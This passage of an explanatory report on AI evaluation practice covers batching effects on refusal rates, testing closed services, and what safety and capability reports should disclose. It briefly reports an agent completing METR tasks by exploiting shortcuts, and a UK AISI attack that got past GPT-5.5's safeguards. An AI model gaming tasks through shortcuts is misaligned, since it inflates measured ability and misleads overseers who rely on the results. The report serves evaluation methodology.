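The number of changes matters as well as their direction. If the split had been 8 to 7, the refusal rate would have moved by only 0.1 points, but batching would still have changed the outcome for 1.5% of prompts. Grading mistakes can also undermine the test. If only four of the 15 changes were real, even a split of 4 to 0 would happen by chance one time in eight. The coin-toss calculation assumes that the changes are independent, so a prompt that changes under several batch conditions should count only once.

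At a rate of 0.16%, a tester would need about 3,750 prompts to see six real changes on average. Six is the smallest number of changes that can be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only if all six go in the same direction.

Kadadekar needed far fewer prompts for his final experiment because he chose 55 that had already changed labels in earlier tests. He reran them on an H100 processor in vLLM's ordinary and batch-invariant modes. Labels changed for 22 prompts in the ordinary mode and for none in the batch-invariant mode, where the text didn't change either. By the paired test, a 22-to-0 split would happen by chance about once in two million times. This is convincing evidence that batching caused the changes on that system, but because of how he selected the prompts, 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes refusals.

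Batch-invariant computation gives a borderline prompt the same outcome every time, but for some prompts that outcome will be a harmful answer, so it doesn't make a model safer.

### A small effect of uncertain size

Kadadekar concludes that batching has a real but small effect on refusals. The evidence that the effect exists is good, but the 0.16% figure is much less certain because it depends on one person's reading of 63 replies and on models much smaller than most commercial ones.

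The 0.16% rate may also be too low for many servers. Kadadekar ran the models in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, token probabilities typically varied five to ten times as much in BF16 as in FP16. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk of flipping rises roughly in proportion to the rounding noise. If refusals follow the same pattern, the rate in BF16 could be about 1%. Larsen found a much higher rate of label changes at temperature 0, which also suggests that 0.16% isn't an upper limit, although Larsen's rate included partial answers and its cause was uncertain.

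Kadadekar also says that quantization has a much larger effect than batching, and advises operators to test it first. Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits to save memory. The claim is plausible because quantization changes the weights for every request, while batching changes only how the computer rounds its sums. But the paper refers to companion studies for the comparison and gives no figures, so it doesn't establish how much larger the effect is. The two effects can also combine, since less precise arithmetic makes the order of additions matter more.

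None of the four experiments covered very large models, models spread across several processors, or temperatures above 0. Fu and colleagues argue that shifts in token probabilities could substantially affect replies at higher temperatures. For a single reply, however, the random choice of tokens should matter much more than these shifts. If server load moves a model's chance of refusing a request between 48% and 52%, the model still refuses about half the time whatever the load.

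Kadadekar's advice to test refusals at the batch sizes used in production is sensible and easy to follow for an operator who runs an open model. Even at a rate of 0.16%, batching would change the outcome of about 1,600 in every million requests like those in the test.

### Testing a closed service

An outside tester of a commercial service can't see or set the batch size or turn on batch-invariant computation. Sending more requests at once may not change the batch size much, because one customer's traffic may be only a small part of the provider's total. Fu and colleagues suggest that outsiders might be able to infer a provider's load or hardware from variations in its output, but they didn't test this.

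The tester can still compare quiet and busy periods, for example by sending each prompt twice in a quiet period and once in a busy one. Slower replies are a rough sign of heavy load. If outcomes differ more often between the quiet and busy periods than between the two quiet runs, something related to load or time of day is probably affecting them. The cause could be batching, but the provider may also have sent busy-period requests to different hardware, a fallback model or an updated filter.

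A change of date can make it look as if server load has changed a model's answers. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so the model receives different text after midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that when a test ran over two days, this alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different replies on different processors. A tester who compares replies from a quiet night and a busy afternoon should check that the date, and anything else the software adds to the prompt, is the same in both.

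The size of a change can help identify its cause. If a service's refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% at busy times, rounding is probably not the cause, because it changed few outcomes in Kadadekar's tests and those changes partly cancelled out. A filter or a fallback model is more likely, so the tester should check the stop reasons and model names first.

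## What a report should state

A published refusal or failure rate is easy to misread unless the report states the number of attempts, how errors were handled and which filters were running. Several organisations proposed standards for such reports in 2025 and 2026. Most are advisory, and none covers everything a reader needs to interpret a test with repeated queries.

### Three kinds of claim

In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that outside evaluators first decide which of three claims they want to support, because each claim needs a different harness. In the table, elicitation means the methods a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance or worst behaviour.

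| Claim | Suitable harness | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do tasks of this kind | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, elicitation methods, budget, cost, time, and why the set-up fits the claim |
| System A does better than system B | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
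| The safeguards withstand this kind of attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | Behaviour tested, safeguard settings, attack strategy, harness and budget |

A result that supports one claim may be poor evidence for another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better on long computer-security exercises when the harness condenses earlier work so the model can keep using it. Results from a shared harness without this feature could still support a comparison between models, but they would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

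A report should also state the token budget. According to OpenAI, UK AISI raised the budget in one security test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising in this way as a lower bound on ability. It doesn't explain whether the 59% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. A score of 20% would rise to about 32% in the first case and to 79% in the second.

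OpenAI's definition of the budget includes attempts and retries as well as tokens, turns, elapsed time and computing cost. It also wants capability reports to state whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised. Where testers make repeated attempts, it suggests giving the expected cost per success, since an attack that rarely works may still be worth trying if attempts are cheap. For a single task with a success probability of p,

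expected cost per success = cost per attempt / p

The cost per success can mislead if a report gives only an average. Suppose each attempt costs $5, and half the tasks succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half on 1%. Dividing total spending by total successes gives about $48, but a success costs $25 on average for the easier tasks and $500 for the harder ones.

OpenAI's interest as a developer matters most in its proposals about Codex, its own coding harness. It suggests Codex as one option for comparing coding agents from different companies, and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test OpenAI's models. The baseline is a reasonable request because many customers use those models in Codex. Comparing companies' agents in Codex could favour OpenAI if its models are better adapted to it than other companies' models are. The choice of harness can change a ranking.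 On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that it changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

OpenAI's list of disclosures omits confidence intervals, the grader's error rate and the number of attempts lost to technical errors. The list is written for third-party evaluators, but readers need the same details when a developer tests its own model.

### Binding rules and official advice

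Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A separate code of practice describes how providers can fulfil this legal duty. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a provider that follows it complies with the Act. Other providers have to prove compliance another way.

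A report should state the test's attempt budget and retry rules, because nobody can repeat the test properly without them. Appendix 3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This means the result should be correct for the conditions tested, carry over to real use and come out the same when someone repeats the test. In the code's safety chapter, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, signatories also recognise that they will often have "to adopt at least the state of the art" in their methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

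The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the code as requiring elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, for example by adapting computing budgets and rate limits. On that reading, a safety test should allow as many attempts as a realistic misuser could make, as OpenAI also argues.

In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft in three parts, one of which covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's AI centre has continued to issue drafts under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.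 In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* asked for comments on a draft about uplift, the help an AI system gives people beyond what they could already do.

The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on AI 800-2 and is also advice. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It tells evaluators to "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation" and to document the number. They should also

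- report standard errors or intervals;
- state how they combined repeated trials, for instance as an average or as pass@k;
- record the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on;
- keep full logs from both the tested model and any model grader;
- check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

These recommendations cover much of what a reader needs for a capability test. But the network excludes safeguard and refusal testing from its scope, where the number of attempts can change a result most. Its examples of settings to record don't include retry or stopping rules. It also suggests searching logs for refusal phrases, but in that passage it asks for a human check only of model-based scanners. Nguyen and colleagues' keyword-matching results show that keyword searches need checking too.

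NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, is more precise about statistical methods. It introduces a report, AI 800-3, that separates benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval is wider for generalized accuracy, as in the earlier example of 200 requests. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report that gives an interval should state which accuracy the interval is for.

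NIST also demonstrates a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions, which NIST says evaluators should disclose. An average can also hide differences in how consistently models answer the same question. In one comparison, a set of AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on logic questions about whether arguments are valid. Some table questions were much harder than others, but results for each one were more consistent. The models more often got the same logic question right on one attempt and wrong on another, so retrying would help more with the logic questions.

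Without intervals, readers can mistake noise for an effect. Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the set-up the same.

### What developers publish

Developers' own reports give some of these details. In its comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute notes pass@5 results in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stating the number of attempts is useful, but a pass@5 score leaves the single-attempt rate uncertain. A score of 40% could mean that the model answers 40% of the questions correctly on every attempt and never answers the rest, or that it has a 9.7% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt.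 Reporting the single-attempt rate as well would distinguish between these cases.

Developers sometimes also disclose exclusions and the effect of safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that it didn't run 23 SWE-bench Verified problems, and Anthropic reported separate scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither disclosure replaces a count of refusals and errors for each test.

In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST writes that reports from developers and researchers often lack key details needed to assess validity, and that many model comparisons ignore uncertainty. This describes AI reports in general, so it doesn't establish how often system cards omit intervals.

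OpenAI's proposals contain one result that readers can interpret and one they can't. The first is from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. METR initially estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Reviewers who read the runs found that the agent had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Because both figures and the reason for the change are public, readers who disagree with the exclusion can still see how much it affects the estimate.

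The second result is from UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found one attack that produced prohibited computer-security content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. This shows that the safeguards could fail, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of requests, the number of attempts per request or the resources needed to develop the attack. Readers therefore can't tell whether the attack works on the first attempt or only once in 500, which would be a much less serious problem.

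### A minimum report

The table below combines the official advice and OpenAI's list with the missing items, and fills them in for an invented safety test.

| Item | Why readers need it | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It determines the right harness and rate | How often people who repeat a harmful request get a harmful answer |
| System, safeguards and dates | Models and filters change | Model X, version 2.1; provider's filters on; no fallback; 5 to 7 October 2026 |
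| Requests and attempts | Repeats are not new requests | 400 requests, unmodified; ten attempts each in new conversations; temperature 1 |
| Outcomes before exclusions | Readers can calculate their own rates | 2,900 model refusals, 640 provider blocks, 120 answers flagged as harmful, 300 other replies, 40 errors |
| Retry rule | Retries can hide refusals and errors | Up to three resends of a lost call (212 in all); none after a refusal or block |
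| Stopping rule | Stopping at a success can bias the rate | Ten attempts at every request, whatever the outcomes |
| Load and resources | Traffic and limits cause errors | 10 connections; two-minute time limit; no tools |
| Grader error | Mistakes build up over attempts | Hand check of 136 requests, described below |
| Cost | Cheap attempts make repetition practical | $80, or $0.67 per flagged answer |

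The report should also state rates for several attempt budgets, with an interval for each, because readers can't work out the rate for one budget from the rate for another. In the invented test, the grader flagged at least one reply to 48 of the 400 requests.

| Attempts per request | Recorded attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 5.9% to 10.5% |
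| 10 | 12.0% | 9.2% to 15.6% |

These intervals treat the 400 requests, not the 4,000 attempts, as independent. The middle rate comes from applying the standard any-attempt estimate to each request's ten outcomes.

The testers then read every reply to the 48 flagged requests and to 88 of the other 352, chosen at random. They found a harmful reply to 36 of the flagged requests and 2 of the 88 unflagged ones. Scaling the 2 to all 352 gives 8, so the corrected rate for ten attempts is 44 out of 400, or 11.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The correction is small only because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, which the testers couldn't have known without the hand check.

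Errors add a different kind of uncertainty. The 40 attempts lost to errors affected 25 requests, 22 of which had no flagged reply. If the lost attempts had produced a flagged reply for all 22, the recorded rate would be 70 out of 400, or 17.5%. It is unlikely to be that high, because most attempts end in refusals or blocks, but readers can't calculate this upper limit unless the report gives these counts.

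The outcome counts also let readers answer questions that the testers didn't ask. The model refused 72.5% of all attempts, and refusals and filter blocks together account for 88.5% of them. The model refused 87% of the attempts that neither the filter nor an error stopped.

An accurate headline for this test would be "With filters on, model X gave a harmful answer to about 11% of 400 requests within ten attempts each." The test didn't measure how often skilled attackers would succeed, because the testers sent the requests unmodified.

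### Objections to fuller reporting

The most obvious objection is cost, since ten attempts per request cost ten times as much as one. The invented test costs $80, but 4,000 runs of an agent at $20 each would cost $80,000. Epoch AI says testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, but to save money it made only four runs per provider in its own comparison.

Most of the minimum report takes almost no extra work because the harness already records outcomes, retries, settings and dates. Repeated attempts and hand grading are the expensive parts. Reading up to ten replies to each of 136 requests would take about 23 hours at a minute per reply. A tester with less money can repeat a random subset of requests or check fewer replies, and report the wider interval that results. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. It is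 sensible to start with outcome counts and retry rules, since they are easy to report and readers can't reconstruct them later.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing full logs than to publishing totals. Test questions lose their value if developers train on them, and a provider may not want to reveal how its filters work. OpenAI therefore makes its recommended disclosures subject to security and confidentiality concerns. A tester can still publish a file that numbers each request and lists the outcome of each attempt, without the text. Anyone could calculate every rate in the second table from that file. But they couldn't judge whether the requests were realistic or the grader was right, so an auditor or regulator would need the full logs. An exception for confidentiality is easy to abuse, so the report should name each item it withholds and give the reason.

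Detailed results could help attackers by showing them which methods work, which subjects have weak safeguards and how long to persist. That is a good reason to withhold harmful prompts and replies, and to delay results for a subject until the developer has fixed the weakness. But it is a poor reason to withhold the attempt budget, because an attacker can learn by trying that repetition works, while a customer comparing two products can't easily find out that one company allowed a single attempt in its tests and the other allowed 100. Some overall rates will still encourage attackers, and testers have to weigh that against the value of an honest comparison.

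The last objection is that standard harnesses understate what models can do, and there is good evidence for it. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between two ways of connecting to its own model. The minimum report allows any harness, as long as the tester describes it. A tester with enough resources can publish two scores, one from a shared harness for comparison and one from the best available set-up.

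A customised harness can also overstate ability if the tester adjusts it until the score on the test questions rises. The International Network therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and reporting results only on the rest. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the reported score. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the margin of error would grow from about 6 points to between 10 and 12.
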